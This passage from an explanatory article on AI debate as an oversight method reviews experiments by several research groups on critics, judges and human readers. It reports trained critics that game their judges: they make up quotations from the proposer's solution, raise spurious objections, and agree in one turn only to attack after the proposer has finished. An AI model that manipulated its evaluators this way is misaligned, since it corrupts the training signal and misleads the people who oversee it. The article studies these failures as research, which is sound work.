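Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. A single critique then gave much less protection. Letting Alice reply restored her accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge and a single critique. Here a longer debate nearly made up for a weaker judge, as the theory predicts, though only for this one reduction in the judge's ability.

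Bob, however, did not learn to argue well. In early trials with no limit on length, he wrote more and more, won almost every debate and made the judge useless. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Even with the limits, he used bold type and capital letters, quibbled over the wording of problems and, against the handicapped judge, made up quotations from Alice's solution. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. But the word limits also prevent critics from fully explaining some real errors, which take more than 150 words to explain.

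Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about Bob's honesty. They compare him to a defence attorney, who argues the client's side whatever the truth, and note that only Alice's first answer is used after training. If Bob attacks everything, Alice has to write solutions that survive attack. This is a reasonable way to train Alice, but it gives up part of the 2018 proposal, in which telling the truth was supposed to be the best strategy for both players.

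One of the team's side experiments bears directly on that hope. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions well when the researchers rewarded him for correct classifications, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts either barely responded to his arguments or changed too erratically for him to learn from them. The claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie assumes that the judge responds to the refutation.

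The gap in ability between the judge and Alice was also narrow. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the new problems unaided, and the best Alice trained by debate solved three-quarters. Neither player came close to the almost perfect play that the 2025 safety case assumes.

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026, with less encouraging results. They trained a Qwen3 model on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The solutions improved, but the critic learned to win with harsh and spurious objections, and the judge rejected a growing share of correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree in the first and attack in the second, after the proposer had finished. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the choice of problems affected the result. The Qwen3 model could already solve most of them, and they think Wells and colleagues therefore limited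 its reasoning so that it would have something to learn.

Alice can improve even as the judge gets worse, because a judge that rejects most solutions still provides a usable signal as long as it rejects wrong ones more often than right ones. The risk is that this difference shrinks as the critic gets better at winning, and without an answer key nobody would notice.

### Does the critic have to be an opponent?

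Debate differs from ordinary criticism because both sides train against each other. Google DeepMind's preliminary runs suggest that this matters, since Alice did no better with a critic that did not train alongside her than with no critic.

Arcadia Alignment, a debate research group, found otherwise in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). To avoid the cost of training, it generated many responses and chose among them. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, about 52,500 responses in all. Picking the solution the judge rates highest out of ten imitates a proposer trained against the judge. Picking the most damaging critique imitates a trained critic, and the two kinds of selection pressure can be varied separately.

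The group tried this on 28 questions involving programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made the chosen solutions less accurate, and adding a critique prevented this. But choosing the most damaging critiques, instead of taking whatever the critic wrote first, made no measurable difference. If that holds in general, developers could get the benefit of critiques by instructing an ordinary model to criticise, and the self-play central to the 2018 proposal would be unnecessary.

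The experiment was probably too weak a test to settle this. The debaters had their private reasoning turned off, some tasks left little room for improvement, and picking the best of ten applies much less pressure than a long training run. Alice may need many rounds of practice to find the blind spots of a critic that never changes. Arcadia Alignment itself suggests that a trained critic might matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit an untrained one.

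### Which judges does a critic help?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests when a critic is useful by pairing strong models with weaker judges from the same company. The strong model proposes a solution. A second copy of the model reads it, decides whether to agree and explains why, and the two then exchange further arguments. The judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

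They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. This matters because judges tend to agree with whoever is talking. If 61% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything has 61% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

A later version of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, covers eight combinations of models and tasks:

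| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Proposer argues alone | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
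| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count gains from debate in five of eight comparisons with a proposer who argues alone. Comparing debate with showing the judge only the solution is a stricter test, and debate helps in four of the eight. In mathematics, every judge did worse after hearing the proposer argue than with the solution alone, so part of debate's apparent gain there came from undoing that harm. The weakest judge did better with the solution alone than with either the proposer's argument or the debate.

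In the original five pairings, on code and logic, debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the three pairings that gained, judges did some checking of their own in at least 91% of their correct debate verdicts. In the other two, adding a critic made judges check less. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts when the proposer argued alone, but in 31% when there was a critic, whose disagreement it summarised as if it were testimony.

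Even the better judges relied heavily on the critic. The stronger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that judges were probably often just rubber-stamping the critic. A full debate helped the judge no more than a single critique did. A reader objected that a critic who is free to agree is part of a "scaffolded grader", not an adversary, and the researchers agreed that their game was not adversarial.

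The results fit the idea that a judge below some minimum gains nothing from debate. This minimum, the first condition on the judge, may be Irving's threshold, the conjectured level of ability above which a judge can oversee systems far beyond it. It varied with the subject, since the gpt-oss judge did better with debate than with one-sided argument on mathematics but not on code. There are few pairings, and they all differ in general ability as well, so we can't tell where the minimum lies or exactly what it consists of.

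These experiments did not test the other half of the conjecture, which is the important one, because every judge was only somewhat weaker than its debaters. Evidence from wider gaps in ability counts against it. According to Elasky and colleagues, a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues compared oversight methods in four games and found that debate did best at a fixed gap in ability, but that every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

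### What about human judges?

Irving's conjecture was about people, but most of the recent experiments leave them out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants in all. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Each participant chose between two specific claims, read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again.

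Among people who read debates, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single AI adviser, assigned to a true or a false claim, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate readers changed their minds in the right direction more often than in the wrong one, as Irving hoped a biased judge who is willing to be corrected would. But they started well below the 50% that guessing would give, and with roughly a hundred people in each condition, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Judgments that are wrong four times in ten would also make a poor training signal.

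When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Three-quarters of the judgments that people held with at least 85% confidence were correct, but these made up only 28% of the total.

Model judges reading the same debates had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In many settings where researchers instructed models to start from a false belief, debate made them hold it more firmly. Results with model judges are therefore a doubtful guide to how people would judge, and results with people are a doubtful guide to how models would. This is a problem for the field because paying people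 to judge the enormous number of debates that training requires would be too expensive.

### What the laboratories adopted

OpenAI made its largest public commitment to the problem in July 2023, when it set up the Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and aimed to solve the alignment of superhuman AI within four years, partly by building an automated alignment researcher. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

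The team's best-known idea, weak-to-strong generalization, differs from amplification and debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines it as the question of whether a strong model can exceed the abilities of its weaker supervisor when trained on the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues, including Leike, Sutskever and Jeff Wu, tested this by having weak models supervise strong ones and found that the weak labels could bring out abilities the supervisors lacked. This approach leaves the flaws in the training signal and relies on the strong model to generalise past them. Amodei had taken a similar view in his blackboard argument with Irving.

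Critic models stayed closer to the original plan. William Saunders, formerly of Ought, published research on them in 2022 with Wu, Ouyang and Leike, and McAleese and colleagues extended it to code in 2024. According to Elasky and colleagues, model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also reported problems that weren't there. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise. Critique keeps the first two steps of a debate, an answer and an objection, and leaves out the rest. Those two steps may have been most of what was useful at the time, given how little rebuttals have added since.

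AI feedback has gone further than either. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written set of principles and its judgments replace many human labels. Elasky and colleagues write that training on fuzzy work relies substantially on human experts, model ratings, or both. Usually one model grades another, with no opponent to point out what the grader missed.

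Brown-Cohen and Kenton, at Google DeepMind, expect each generation of models to supply rewards for training the next. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for a person to read in time to give feedback. They think people would design the rules of the debate, audit the results and improve the rules, but not judge individual answers. This is a forecast. Neither it nor the published work on critics shows how much such help goes into the models the three companies now sell. The Google DeepMind team plans to try debate next on fuzzy tasks, which have no answer key, and suggests using a more powerful model instead.
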